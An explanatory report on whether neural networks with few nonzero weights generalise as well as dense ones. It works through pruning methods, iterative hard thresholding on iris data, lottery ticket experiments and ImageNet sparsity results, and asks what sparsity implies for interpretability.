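# Whether a neural network with few nonzero weights can generalise as well as a dense one, and how much of it must then be understood

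## Weights, zeros and what it means to generalise as well

An artificial neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training changes them until the formula's outputs fit a set of examples. A large language model has billions of weights. In many networks, most weights can be removed with little effect. *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (Hoefler, Alistarh and colleagues, 2021), a survey of more than 300 papers, reports that current methods shrink models 10 to 100 times by setting weights to zero, without significant loss of accuracy. Does the reduced network do as well on new data as the full one? If so, can a person who wants to understand it ignore everything except the weights that remain?

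### One small layer

A single-layer network could sort apples from pears using three measurements, roundness, height and greenness. For each output, a layer multiplies every input by a separate weight and adds up the products. This network has two outputs, a score for "apple" and a score for "pear", so it needs six weights, plus a constant for each score, called a bias. Biases count as weights too, which makes eight in all.

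| | Roundness | Height | Greenness | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple score | 1.5 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Pear score | −0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

A fruit that measures 1, 2 and 1 gets an apple score of 1.5 − 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.5 and a pear score of 0.5, so it is labelled an apple. The standard formula 1/(1 + e^−lead) converts the lead of 1.0 into a probability of 0.73 that the fruit is an apple. If it is one, the loss on this example is minus the natural logarithm of 0.73, or 0.31. The loss would be zero if the right label had a probability of 1, and it becomes large as that probability approaches 0.

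Training loss is the average of this quantity over the training examples, and training lowers it through many small changes to the weights. Test loss is the same average over examples kept out of training. Test accuracy is the share of those examples that get the right label. Hoefler and colleagues define generalisation as performance on unseen data from the same distribution as the training data. People also talk about the gap between training and test performance. A network with 100% training accuracy and 80% test accuracy has a gap of 20 points. A small gap doesn't show that a network performs well, since a network that guesses at random has almost no gap. "Generalises as well" therefore has to mean having equally good test loss or test accuracy.

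Larger networks stack layers, so the outputs of one become the inputs of the next. Each output unit is called a neuron. Between layers, the network applies a simple nonlinear function, commonly ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero.

### Why loss and accuracy level off at different points

Suppose the fruit layer labels every training fruit correctly and eight out of ten test fruits, always with a lead of exactly 1 for the label it outputs. Training loss is then 0.31 and test loss 0.51. Tripling all eight weights triples every score, so every lead becomes 3 and no label changes. Training loss drops to 0.05, but test loss rises to 0.65 because each of the two mislabelled fruits now has a loss of 3.05. Test accuracy stays at 80%, while the gap between training and test loss grows from 0.2 to 0.6.

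This happens in real networks. *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (2020) describes an image classifier that labelled all its training images correctly by epoch 300 (an epoch is one pass through the training set) but kept growing more confident about some of them up to epoch 350. Loss and accuracy can also move in opposite directions. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) followed a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs in 100 classes. Late in training, its test loss got worse while its test error fell from 29% to 27%. A few examples can account for much of such a divergence, as the two mislabelled fruits do above. *Too Sharp, Too Sure* (2026) makes a similar point about calibration, the match between a network's confidence and how often it is right. Once most examples are safely on the correct side of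 the boundary, the few near or beyond it can dominate.

Those examples concern longer training, but extra weights can have the same effect. Guo and colleagues found that deeper and wider networks were more overconfident. They attribute this to the same mechanism, in which a network with more capacity can keep lowering its training loss by raising its confidence, even after it labels its training examples correctly. Training loss may therefore keep improving at sizes where test accuracy no longer does. The size at which a measure stops improving is its plateau, and a claim that some number of weights is "enough" means little without a stated measure.

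### Zeros, masks and other things called sparse

Pruning means setting weights to zero, and magnitude pruning picks the ones with the smallest absolute values. If we keep the three largest in the fruit layer, 1.5, −0.6 and 0.4, the other five become zero. The layer then has a nonzero count (written L0) of 3, a sparsity of 5/8 or 62.5%, and a density of 37.5%. Its mask, the pattern of places where a weight may be nonzero, is 1 0 0 0 in the apple row and 1 1 0 0 in the pear row. The example fruit now scores 1.5 for apple and 0.2 for pear, so the layer still classifies it as an apple. There are 56 ways to choose three places out of eight, so recording the mask takes extra bits, which some guarantees on test error must include.

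A zero weight is zero for every input. With ReLU, a neuron outputs zero whenever its weighted sum is negative, which may happen for one input and not the next. Even then, all its weights are still in place, and an explanation of the network has to cover them. Hoefler and colleagues call sparsity in neuron outputs ephemeral, because it holds for one example only, and distinguish it from sparsity in the model itself.

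Mixture-of-experts models cause more confusion, since people often call them sparse too. They contain many parallel blocks, called experts, and a routing step that sends each input through a few of them. With eight equal experts and two in use at a time, the model leaves three quarters of the expert weights unused on any given word, but uses them on other words. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, class these models as weight-dense because almost all their weights are nonzero. Frantar, Riquelme and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Sparsely-Connected Foundation Models*, also point out that a mixture of experts runs faster but needs extra memory, whereas zero weights can save both time and memory.

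### Three ways to get a sparse network

The most common way to make a sparse network is to train a dense one fully, prune it, and then train the remaining weights a little more to recover lost accuracy. The early pruning papers used this method. Hoefler and colleagues note that it conveniently provides the original dense network as a baseline.

Pruning can also happen during training. In *The Journey Matters*, Jin, Humayun and colleagues (2025) first trained language models with all their weights. They then continued training while removing a fixed fraction of the remaining weights every 100 steps, smallest first, and finally trained the weights that were left without removing any more. They tried about 80 combinations of schedule, sparsity and training length. Starting the removal after 25% of the total computation and ending it at 75% gave close to the lowest loss.

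The remaining route is to limit the number of nonzero weights and train within that limit. Damadi, Zolfaghari and colleagues (2024), in *Learning a Sparse Neural Network using IHT*, aim to minimise the training loss with at most s nonzero weights. Their algorithm takes an ordinary training step, keeps the s largest weights, sets the rest to zero, and repeats. A zero weight can return if a later step makes it large enough, so training determines which weights are nonzero as well as their values. Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Data Is Scarce*, also hold the sparsity constant, but they change which weights are nonzero by dropping the smallest and activating others at random. This route overlaps with pruning during training in some cases. Gao and colleagues, for example, keep only the largest weights after every step, but they start with a fully dense network and tighten the limit as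 training proceeds.

### What to compare a sparse network with

Whether a sparse network does "as well" depends heavily on which dense network it is compared with. A parent comparison uses the dense network of the same architecture. A size-matched comparison uses a smaller dense network with the same number of nonzero weights, and a compute-matched comparison uses a dense network that took the same amount of computation to train. The results of these comparisons can differ widely, as an invented example shows. In this example, one unit of computation is a million weights trained for a thousand steps.

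| Network | Nonzero weights | Training steps | Computation | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense parent | 10 million | 100,000 | 1,000 | 91% |
| Sparse network | 1 million | 100,000 before pruning, 100,000 after | 2,000 | 91% |
| Small dense network | 1 million | 200,000 | 200 | 88% |
| Small dense network, trained longer | 1 million | 2,000,000 | 2,000 | 93% |

The sparse network scores the same as its parent, but it was trained for twice as many steps, so the comparison favours it. It scores three points higher than a dense network of its own size trained for the same number of steps, but two points lower when that dense network is given the same amount of computation.

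The computation column counts all ten million of the sparse network's weights even after pruning, because ordinary hardware still performs the multiplications by zero. If the software could skip the zeros, the sparse network would have used 1,100 units, the small comparison network would get only 1.1 million steps, and the result might change.

Much of the pruning literature compares a pruned network with the dense network it came from. Hoefler and colleagues describe the typical result: as sparsity rises, accuracy first improves slightly, then holds over a long range, then falls steeply. Frantar and colleagues argue that this comparison is too easy a test for transformers, the architecture behind current language models, when training data are plentiful, because dense transformers keep improving with more training and smaller dense versions also perform well. If half of a model's weights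 are pruned after 100,000 steps, the fair comparison is with a dense model half the size, trained for 200,000 steps plus extra training equal to the compute used for pruning.

In their own results, the verdict depends on which dense model the sparse one is compared with. With the same amount of training data, an image model at 75% sparsity performed about as well as a dense one with 2.17 times its nonzero count. It therefore does better than a dense model of its own nonzero count, but worse than its parent, which has four times as many nonzero weights. At matched computation, Jin and colleagues found that sparse training at 20% to 80% sparsity reached the same loss as dense training and ended with a smaller model. They left pruned weights out of their count of computation, although their software still computed with them. Wu and colleagues studied training that repeats a limited stock of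 text. The formula they fitted to their runs predicts that, with 1.3 billion distinct tokens (words or pieces of words), a sparse model can match the best dense one with about an eighth of the training computation.

Comparisons between mixture-of-experts models and dense ones also depend on which weights are counted. *Dense vs Sparse Pretraining at Tiny Scale* (2026) reports that mixture-of-experts models do better than dense models with as many weights as they use on one input, but still do worse than dense models with the same total number of weights.

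For someone who wants a network that people can understand, the resources needed for training may be secondary. A comparison with a small dense network that has the same number of nonzero weights is harder to dismiss. If the small network generalises equally well, the zeros have not improved accuracy, and any argument for them must be that they make the network easier to understand.

### From few weights to few explanations

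That case is the inference that if few weights suffice, few need to be understood. The "central research bet" of OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) is a cautious version of this, that a network whose neurons each have only a few dozen connections may be simpler and easier to understand than one whose neurons each have thousands.

The inference combines two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that a network with few nonzero weights does as well on new data as a dense one, which test results can settle once the comparison is fixed. The second is that anyone who can account for the nonzero weights can account for the network, and that this gets easier as their number falls. Accuracy figures cannot test this second claim. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) observe in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* that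 the zero weights are trivially interpretable because they contribute nothing; the open question is whether the nonzero weights are interpretable too.

A sparse network may still be hard to understand. Keeping one per cent of a billion weights leaves ten million. The three weights left in the fruit layer are easy to read largely because their inputs have names, whereas deep inside a large network the inputs to a weight are the outputs of other neurons, which may not correspond to anything a person would recognise. Hoefler and colleagues noted in 2021 that the early reports of better interpretability came from models with tens to hundreds of weights, and they left open whether the improvement would carry over to models with millions or billions. Still, even if a sparse network is a point less accurate than a dense one, it might be far easier to follow.

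"Understanding" a network covers both inspecting it and verifying it. Inspecting a network means following its computation, as researchers do in mechanistic interpretability. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes this field as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. A person inspecting the pruned fruit layer can see within a minute that the label is "apple" whenever 2.1 times roundness exceeds 0.4 times height. Verifying a network means proving that it has some stated property for every input in a given range, for example that it labels any fruit with roundness of at least 1 and height of at most 5 an apple. Testing any number of individual fruits would not prove this, but one line of arithmetic does, since 2.1 times roundness is then at least 2.1 and 0.4 times height is at most 2.

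A computer may prove a property of a network whose computation nobody can follow, and a person who follows a computation may still miss an input on which it goes wrong. A proof applies only to the network it was written for. In the original dense layer, a fruit with roundness 1, height 5 and greenness 0 scores 1.1 for apple and 1.5 for pear, so the property that holds after pruning does not hold there.

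## A flower classifier with fifteen parameters

Damadi and colleagues used a network only slightly larger than the fruit layer. It takes four measurements of an iris flower and outputs a score for each of three species, which requires 12 weights and 3 biases. They asked whether a version with few nonzero parameters could come close to the full network's loss, and whether an algorithm with a mathematical guarantee would find it. They were motivated partly by the lottery ticket hypothesis, the conjecture that large networks contain small subnetworks that would train just as well on their own.

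### One step of the algorithm

The algorithm is iterative hard thresholding, described earlier, which alternates training steps with keeping only the s largest parameters. Blumensath and Davies devised it in 2008 to reconstruct signals from few measurements. It starts from a list with at most s nonzero parameters. Each training step subtracts a small multiple of the gradient, which records how fast the loss rises as each parameter increases. This usually makes every parameter nonzero, so the algorithm then sets all but the s largest to zero. In symbols, the new parameters are H_s(θ − γ∇f(θ)), where θ is the current list, f is the loss, γ is the step size and H_s means "keep the s largest".

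The theory comes from *Gradient Properties of Hard Thresholding Operator* (Damadi and Shen, 2022), which illustrates it with a loss that has four parameters, two of which may be nonzero. Here is one step from a point in that example, using the paper's step size of 0.06.

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current parameters | 0.6278 | 0 | 0.0177 | 0 |
| Gradient | 0 | −0.3843 | 0 | −0.1070 |
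| After the gradient step | 0.6278 | 0.0231 | 0.0177 | 0.0064 |
| After keeping the two largest | 0.6278 | 0.0231 | 0 | 0 |

The second parameter has replaced the third, so the mask has changed. Ordinary training with the original mask would have changed nothing, because the gradient is zero for both parameters it could adjust.

### Where it stops, and how long a step it can take

For the algorithm to settle at a point, the gradient must be zero for every nonzero parameter. Ignoring signs, the smallest nonzero parameter must also be at least γ times the largest gradient among the parameters that are zero. Otherwise one of the zeros would become larger than it at the next step, as in the table, where 0.0177 is less than 0.06 × 0.3843. Damadi and Shen call a point that meets both conditions HT-stable. If such a point has fewer than s nonzero parameters, the whole gradient must be zero.

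There are six ways to choose two parameters out of four, and each gives one point where the gradient is zero for the chosen pair. Only two of these six points are stable. Damadi and Shen started 4,000 runs close to the four unstable points, and every run ended at one of the stable points within 300 steps.

The loss is 0.42 at one of those two solutions and 0.62 at the other, so a run can settle at a solution that is clearly not the best. The worse solution stops being stable with any step longer than 0.27, because the second parameter would then overtake the fourth. Damadi and Shen put the limit on step size at 0.06, but their own formula gives about 0.48 for these data. A step between 0.27 and 0.48 would therefore have been within the limit and long enough to escape the worse solution.

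The theoretical limit on the step size is 1/L_2s, where L_2s bounds how quickly the gradient changes. Between any two parameter lists with at most s nonzero entries each, the gradient changes by at most L_2s times the distance between them. The subscript is 2s because two such lists can involve up to 2s different parameters. If the gradient changes quickly, a long step can overshoot and raise the loss. Blumensath and Davies later added a way to calculate the step size automatically, described in *How to Use the Iterative Hard Thresholding Algorithm*, so that the method would not depend on how the measurements were scaled.

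Damadi and colleagues estimated L_2s from random trials. In each trial, they gave the network random parameters and kept s of them at random. They then added noise in proportion to the smallest one kept, and kept only the s largest of the resulting parameters. They divided the change in the gradient by the change in the parameters to get one estimate per trial, and used the inverse of the largest estimate as the step size.

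They describe the result as a conservative upper bound, but the largest value in a sample can fall below the true maximum, and the step would then be too long for the guarantee. Their plots suggest the estimates are inaccurate, because the estimated step sizes tended to grow with s. The true limit can only shrink or stay the same as s grows, since any two lists allowed at s = 5 are also allowed at s = 6.

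### Fourteen thousand sparse runs

The iris data give the length and width of a sepal and a petal for each of 150 flowers, 50 each of the species setosa, versicolour and virginica. Damadi and colleagues standardised the measurements by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. For every run they split the flowers at random into 120 for training and 30 for testing. They trained 1,000 sparse networks at each value of s from 1 to 14, and 1,000 dense ones for comparison. They chose the starting values and the starting mask at random. There are 3,003 possible masks at s = 5 and 6,435 at s = 7.

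The algorithm changed which parameters were nonzero. *Unstructured Sparsity*, a page on Damadi's website, shows a network with s = 5 before and after training. Training kept two of the five original nonzero positions and replaced the other three. The trained network labelled 28 of its 30 test flowers correctly.

The number of nonzero parameters needed depended on the measure. Training loss stopped changing beyond about 11, and training accuracy beyond about 10. Test loss levelled off at about 5, and test accuracy was almost constant from about 5, though steadier after 10. Damadi and colleagues conclude that as few as five nonzero parameters may be enough to generalise on these data. They also found that the gradient of one trained network with s = 7 was close to zero for all parameters, as it should be at a stable point.

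A third of the parameters did about as well on new flowers as all fifteen, which seems to favour sparsity, but there are reasons for caution. The runs stopped once the training loss reached about 0.05, so the stopping rule partly explains the flat stretch in training loss. A dense network that could have reached 0.03 would have stopped at the same loss as a sparse one that could not. The results also appear only as plots, in which a difference of a percentage point would be hard to see.

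Each test set also has only 30 flowers, so one flower is worth 3.3 percentage points and a single run cannot reliably distinguish 93% from 97%. Averaging over 1,000 random splits removes much of the chance variation, but every split reuses the same 150 flowers. The network has no hidden layer, so it can only draw straight boundaries between species, which are nearly all it needs for irises. Finally, the experiment compares the sparse network only with its dense parent, not with a smaller dense network, such as one that receives only petal width and has six parameters.

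### Why ten parameters can do the work of fifteen

The training plateau near 10 may have a simple algebraic explanation if the network uses the softmax function to convert its scores into probabilities. Damadi and colleagues do not name their loss function, but *One-Layer NN (Classification)*, a set of notes on Damadi's website about a network with the same four inputs and three outputs, uses softmax. The trained networks printed on the website also produce scores as high as 5.34, which would be strange if training had fitted the scores directly to targets of 0 and 1.

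Softmax extends the formula from the fruit example to any number of classes. The probability of a class is e^score for that class divided by the sum of e^score over all classes. Adding the same number to all three scores multiplies the top and bottom of this fraction by the same factor, so the probabilities don't change.

Each species has five parameters, four weights and a bias. If we add the same five numbers to every species' parameters, any given flower's three scores all shift by the same amount, and again the predictions don't change. *Unsupervised Feature Learning and Deep Learning Tutorial* describes the parameters of such a model as redundant, and course notes from the University of Edinburgh show that, with two classes, one class's weights can be zero.

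Subtracting setosa's five parameters from those of all three species in any dense iris network sets setosa's own parameters to zero. Petal-width weights of 2, 3 and 7, for instance, become 0, 1 and 5. The remaining ten parameters give exactly the same probabilities as the original fifteen. The last five therefore add nothing to what the network can express, which fits a plateau at 10. For accuracy, the argument holds even without softmax, because a label depends only on which score is highest.

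But the zeros have to be placed so that each measurement has a zero weight for one of the three species, and the bias is also zero for one species. Of the 3,003 masks with ten nonzero parameters, 3⁵ = 243 meet this condition, or 8%. With eleven, 30% of masks are flexible enough to match any dense network. This may be why training loss took slightly longer to level off, although the stopping rule makes it hard to tell.

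The same redundancy complicates the convergence guarantee. Damadi and Shen prove that the algorithm converges from any sparse starting point if certain conditions hold. Among them, the parameters must stay bounded while the loss is below a fixed level, and stable points must either have different losses or be isolated from one another. Damadi and colleagues argue that the first condition always holds for common loss functions, and assume that stable points have different losses.

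With softmax, both conditions can fail. A network with three equal biases and no weights gives each species a probability of one third, so its loss stays at 1.10 whether the biases are 1, 1,000 or larger. With 11 or more nonzero parameters, at least one measurement (or the bias) must have a nonzero parameter for all three species. Adding the same tiny amount to those three parameters gives a different point with the same loss and gradient. The theory then still implies that the loss never rises from one step to the next if the steps are short enough, but it no longer guarantees that the parameters converge.

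### Three parameters and 144 flowers

A good iris classifier needs fewer than five parameters. The following example is original to this report. Let x be the standardised petal width, and let the scores be −a·x for setosa, b for versicolour and a·x for virginica. Only three of the fifteen parameters, −a, b and a, are nonzero.

If a = 10 and b = 6, setosa has the highest score when x is below −0.6, virginica when x is above 0.6, and versicolour in between. Petal width averages 1.20 cm across the 150 flowers, with a standard deviation of 0.76 cm, so the cut-offs are at about 0.74 and 1.66 cm.

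| True species | Labelled correctly | Petal widths of the mislabelled flowers |
|---|---|---|
| Setosa | 50 of 50 | none |
| Versicolour | 48 of 50 | 1.7 and 1.8 cm |
| Virginica | 46 of 50 | 1.4, 1.5, 1.5 and 1.6 cm |

The classifier labels 144 of the 150 flowers correctly, or 96%. The cut-offs were chosen using all the flowers, so this is not a score on unseen data. They are not finely tuned, however, since any ratio b/a between 0.53 and 0.65 gives the same labels.

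*Unstructured Sparsity* includes a second trained network with five nonzero parameters, which got 29 of its 30 test flowers right. It has the same form as the hand-built classifier, except that it uses petal length as well as petal width. Its printed weights label 143 or 144 of all 150 flowers correctly, because one flower lies so close to a boundary that its label depends on how the weights were rounded. The two extra parameters do not noticeably improve accuracy.

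The plateau at 5 therefore shows what this algorithm reaches on average from random starts, and fewer parameters can be enough for the task. There are 455 ways to place three nonzero parameters, many of them useless, and a run that settles at a poorer stable point lowers the average.

The algorithm also minimises training loss, not the number of errors, and three parameters cannot bring the loss down to the level at which Damadi and colleagues stopped training. The hand-built classifier has an average loss of about 0.12 over the 150 flowers, more than twice that level, and no choice of a and b brings it below 0.11. A few flowers with petals between 1.4 and 1.8 cm wide account for most of the loss. Extra parameters can reduce it by using the other measurements to separate those flowers, even when very few predicted labels change.

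Finding the smallest sufficient network is very hard in general. Damadi and Shen note that finding the best solution with a limited number of nonzero parameters is NP-hard even for a simple squared loss, so no known method is fast in every case. Guarantees do exist in special settings. Fridovich-Keil and Pilanci (2025) proved in *A Recovery Guarantee for Sparse Neural Networks* that iterative hard thresholding can recover the exact weights of a sparse network with one hidden ReLU layer and a single output, when that network generated the training data from random, normally distributed inputs.

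Their proof relies on listing in advance the patterns in which a neuron can be on or off across the training examples. Once the patterns are fixed, the output is a linear function of the weights, so existing theory for linear problems applies. The proof also requires that every neuron be on for a minimum share of the examples, that any two neurons differ on a minimum share, and that the algorithm keep more weights than the true network has. In small experiments, some with more layers and outputs than the theory covers, the method often did better than repeated magnitude pruning and needed less memory during training. But the guarantee doesn't apply to Damadi and colleagues' experiment, because no sparse network generated the iris species labels.

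### Reading the whole network

A person can understand the three-parameter classifier completely. It labels a flower setosa if its petal is narrower than 0.74 cm, virginica if it is wider than 1.66 cm, and versicolour otherwise. This rule covers every possible input, including ones nobody has measured. The ratio b/a determines the cut-offs, and scaling a and b together changes only the confidence, as it did in the fruit layer.

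Proofs about this classifier take one line. A flower with a petal 1.5 cm wide keeps its versicolour label under any measurement error smaller than 0.16 cm, and nothing about its sepals can change the label. The six errors occur because the petal widths of versicolour and virginica overlap, and no single cut-off between the two species would get fewer than six flowers wrong.

The two trained networks with five nonzero parameters are almost as easy to read, but they need different explanations. The one that classified 29 test flowers correctly uses only petal measurements. It outputs virginica when petal length plus 3.27 times petal width exceeds about 10.3 cm, and setosa when petal length plus 1.68 times petal width is below about 3.75 cm. The one that classified 28 correctly uses all four measurements: sepal length and petal length for setosa, sepal width for versicolour, and petal width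 for virginica.

*Unstructured Sparsity* tests both networks on the same versicolour flower, which has a sepal 3.2 cm wide and a petal 1.5 cm wide, and both label it correctly. If only the sepal width changed, to 3.7 cm, the network that uses all four measurements would switch to virginica. No change to the sepals would affect the other network. So sepal width can change one network's label but not the other's, even though the two have the same number of nonzero parameters and nearly the same test accuracy. Neither result shows whether sepal width matters for telling irises apart.

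A person could also check the same kinds of property by hand in the dense network, though with more arithmetic, because its boundary between any two species is a single linear equation in four measurements.

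## Pruned image classifiers and the lottery ticket experiments

Researchers have compared pruned networks with the dense originals since 1989, when Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, pruned a network that recognised handwritten digits from US postal codes. They trained the network's 2,578 parameters on about 9,300 examples. They hoped pruning would improve its results on new data, because a network with too many weights for its training set tends to generalise poorly.

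### Choosing weights by their effect on the loss

The saliency of a weight is how much the training loss rises when that weight is set to zero. Measuring it directly would mean removing each weight in turn and rerunning the network on all the examples. Le Cun and colleagues instead estimated it as ½hu², where u is the weight's value and h is the curvature of the loss, or how fast its slope changes as the weight changes. At the end of training the slope is close to zero, so the loss near the trained value is roughly a parabola with its minimum there. Moving the weight by d therefore raises the loss by about ½hd², and setting it to zero moves it by u.

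A weight of 0.1 with a curvature of 100 has a saliency of 0.5, while a weight of 1 with a curvature of 0.2 has a saliency of 0.1. The larger weight should therefore be removed first, although magnitude pruning would remove the smaller one.

The formula assumes that training has finished, that the loss stays bowl-shaped as a weight is reduced to zero, and that the effects of removing several weights add up. For roughly the first 800 deletions, or 30% of the parameters, the summed saliencies predicted the rise in training loss well. Beyond that, the loss rose faster than predicted. Retraining the remaining weights reversed most of the increase, and with about 1,500 parameters (60%) deleted, the loss on both the training and test sets was almost the same as before pruning.

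In an older network with 10,000 parameters, the saliencies suggested that an entire layer could be removed. Doing so halved the number of parameters, multiplied the training loss by ten and raised the test loss by 50%, yet the network misclassified fewer test digits. Hassibi and Stork (1992), in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, also accounted for interactions between weights, and reported that both magnitude pruning and Optimal Brain Damage often remove the wrong weights.

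As networks grew, calculating curvature came to require too much computation. In 2015 Song Han and colleagues returned to magnitude pruning in *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Network*. They repeated the cycle of training, pruning and retraining until an image classifier was as sparse as they wanted. Dettmers and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Sparse Networks from Scratch*, describe this cycle as very influential. Han and colleagues found that retraining should start from the surviving weights' trained values. When they gave some layers new random values instead, training no longer found a good solution.

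### The lottery ticket procedure

By 2018, pruning could remove more than 90% of a network's weights without harming accuracy, but experience suggested that training the smaller network from the start gave worse results. In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle and Carbin (2018) found that training it from the start could work if every surviving weight began at the same random value it had in the dense network before training.

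1. Give every weight a random starting value and save a copy.
2. Train the network.
3. Set the smallest 20% of the remaining weights in each layer to zero (10% in the output layer).
4. Return the surviving weights to their saved starting values and go back to step 2.

Only the mask changes from one round to the next. Frankle and Carbin call the sparse network a winning ticket if it matches the test accuracy of the original dense network in at most as many training steps.

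Frankle and Carbin's main example was LeNet-300-100, trained on MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits. The network has 784 inputs, one per pixel, hidden layers of 300 and 100 neurons, and ten outputs. It therefore has 784 × 300 + 300 × 100 + 100 × 10 = 266,200 weights, not counting biases. Each round of training lasted 50,000 steps. They held back 5,000 of the 60,000 training images as a validation set, and measured training speed by the step at which the loss on those images was lowest. They recorded test accuracy at the same step and averaged it over five runs.

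The nonzero counts below follow from the pruning rates.

| Rounds of pruning | Weights left | Nonzero count | Compared with the dense parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51.3% | 136,500 | Faster and more accurate |
| 7 | 21.1% | 56,100 | Lowest validation loss 38% sooner, the fastest result |
| 9 | 13.5% | 36,000 | Over 0.3 points more accurate, the best result |
| 15 | 3.6% | 9,500 | About the same speed and accuracy |
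| 16 | 2.9% | 7,600 | Less accurate |

The gain with 13.5% of the weights left amounts to about 30 of the 10,000 test images. *Stabilizing the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019) reports later runs of the same experiment, in which accuracy was 98.0% for the dense network and 98.3% with 10.7% of the weights left.

After all 50,000 training steps, nearly every network classified the whole training set correctly, but the best sparse networks were up to 0.35 percentage points more accurate on the test set than the dense one. Their gap between training and test accuracy was therefore smaller, which suggests that their higher accuracy when validation loss was lowest was not only due to having fitted the training data better by then.

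The speed measurements exclude the training needed to find the mask. Finding the network with 9,500 weights took fifteen complete training runs. Frankle and Carbin also tried pruning only once, which takes less training. The resulting networks beat the parent's accuracy with between 5.2% and 95% of the weights left, but the best of them were less accurate and less sparse than the best from repeated pruning.

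They also varied the hidden layer sizes. The pruned versions of each dense network fell back to its accuracy when roughly 9,000 to 15,000 weights remained. So for this task, the number of weights that pruning must leave to match the dense network's accuracy depends little on the starting number.

### Mask or starting values?

To separate the effect of the mask from that of the starting values, Frankle and Carbin kept each mask and drew new random starting values. The more heavily these networks were pruned, the more slowly they trained. Their accuracy fell below the parent's when 21.1% of the weights remained, whereas the winning tickets' did so only at 2.9%. At 21%, the winning ticket reached its lowest validation loss 2.5 times faster than the network with new values and was half a percentage point more accurate. Since both networks fitted the training set perfectly by the end, the original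 values had improved generalisation as well as training speed.

The mask also contributes, since on the digits a pruned mask with new starting values did better than a random mask with the same number of weights. Frankle and Carbin suggest this is because the useful pixels are near the centre of the image, so some connections matter more than others. They saw no significant difference between the two kinds of mask in their convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image.

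Weights in the winning ticket moved further during training than the others did, so the ticket's success can't be explained by starting values that were already close to their final values. The starting values also don't have to be exact. Adding random noise half as large as their typical spread barely changed accuracy, and even with noise three times that spread, the networks did better than with entirely new values.

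Frankle and Carbin repeated the experiment with three convolutional networks of 1.7 to 4.3 million weights on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The gains in accuracy were much larger, at 3.3 to 3.5 percentage points, and all three pruned networks stayed above the average accuracy of their dense originals until only about 2% of the weights were left.

Part of this gain could be because the original dense networks were poorly trained. Dropout, a common technique that randomly switches off neurons during training to reduce overfitting, improved the dense networks by 2.1 to 3.0 points. But pruning the networks trained with dropout still added as much as 2.3 to 4.7 points, depending on the network, so pruning did more than make up for the missing dropout.

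### Larger networks need a later starting point

The procedure failed on two deeper CIFAR-10 networks, VGG-19 with 20 million weights and ResNet-18 with about 270,000, when Frankle and Carbin used the usual learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. The original starting values then did no better than new ones. Raising the learning rate gradually from zero over the first 10,000 steps fixed this for VGG-19, and the pruned network matched the dense one with as little as 1.5% of the weights. For ResNet-18, the gradual increase worked only with a lower learning rate than usual.

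Frankle and colleagues found a more general remedy. They rewound the surviving weights to their values from early in training, rather than to their values before it. For VGG-19, 100 steps were enough, about a seventh of an epoch, while ResNet-18 needed 500 steps.

The next experiments used ResNet-50, which has about 25 million weights, and ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. Rewinding the remaining weights to their values at epoch 6 of 90 gave a network that was as accurate as the dense one with only 20% of its weights. With the values from before training, accuracy fell as soon as any weights were pruned, and new random values gave equally poor results.

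Frankle and colleagues' explanation is that a sparse network is sensitive to chance early in training. They trained pairs of identical sparse networks on the same data in different orders and measured how far apart the final weights were. For the digit classifier, the distance was 20.7 for winning tickets and 58.6 for random masks. In VGG-19 and ResNet-18 at the usual learning rate, the pruned networks were no more consistent than random ones unless they were rewound. With rewinding, they were much more consistent, and their accuracy also improved. Consistency and accuracy are correlated here across a few networks, and the causal link between them is offered as a hypothesis.

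With late rewinding, the experiments on these larger networks show only that a good sparse network exists after a short period of dense training, which is weaker than the original claim that one exists among the random starting values.

### ImageNet accuracy by sparsity

In *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks*, Gale, Elsen and Hooker (2019) ran more than 4,000 pruning experiments on ResNet-50 and a translation transformer. Their dense ResNet-50 labelled 76.69% of the ImageNet test images correctly. Gradual magnitude pruning, which removes weights during a single training run, reached 76.52% at 80% sparsity. They trained the sparse network for 1.5 times as many steps as the dense one, left the first layer dense and pruned the last layer to at most 80% sparsity.

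At 90% sparsity, the same method reached 75.2%. Evci, Pedregosa and colleagues used the same code and report 69% accuracy at 98% sparsity in *The Difficulty of Training Sparse Neural Networks* (2019). They too capped the last layer's sparsity at 80%. If the 98% refers only to the other layers, about 3.5% of all the weights remained, because the last layer is large.

More elaborate methods did not do much better. Variational dropout learns how much random noise each weight can tolerate and removes the weights that tolerate the most. It kept accuracy above 70% with fewer than 4% of the weights, but used more than twice the memory. Another method, which penalises every nonzero weight, produced either a fully dense ResNet-50 or one that did no better than guessing.

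Gale and colleagues also took the masks found by pruning and trained new networks keeping only the weights that the masks retained, some from their original starting values and some from new ones. None matched the pruned networks at any sparsity from 50% to 98%, even when those with new values trained for twice as many steps, and the gap grew with sparsity. When Gale and colleagues reused original values, they always took them from before training, so their failure to find winning tickets is consistent with the results on late rewinding.

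### Good sparse solutions that training misses

These failures could mean that the mask allows a good solution only with weights that dense training happens to produce, or that training could reach a good solution but doesn't find it. Evci and colleagues tested this on ResNet-50 by mixing the starting weights with those of the pruned solution in varying proportions, under the same mask, and calculating the training loss of each mixture. The loss fell all the way from the starting weights to the pruned solution, whether the starting weights were the original ones or new ones.

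So a straight downhill path led to a good solution, and training still missed it, possibly because the path is nearly flat for a long stretch and drops sharply only near the end. Training moves in the steepest downhill direction at each point. Knowing that the path exists doesn't help anyone find it, since drawing it requires already having the pruned solution.

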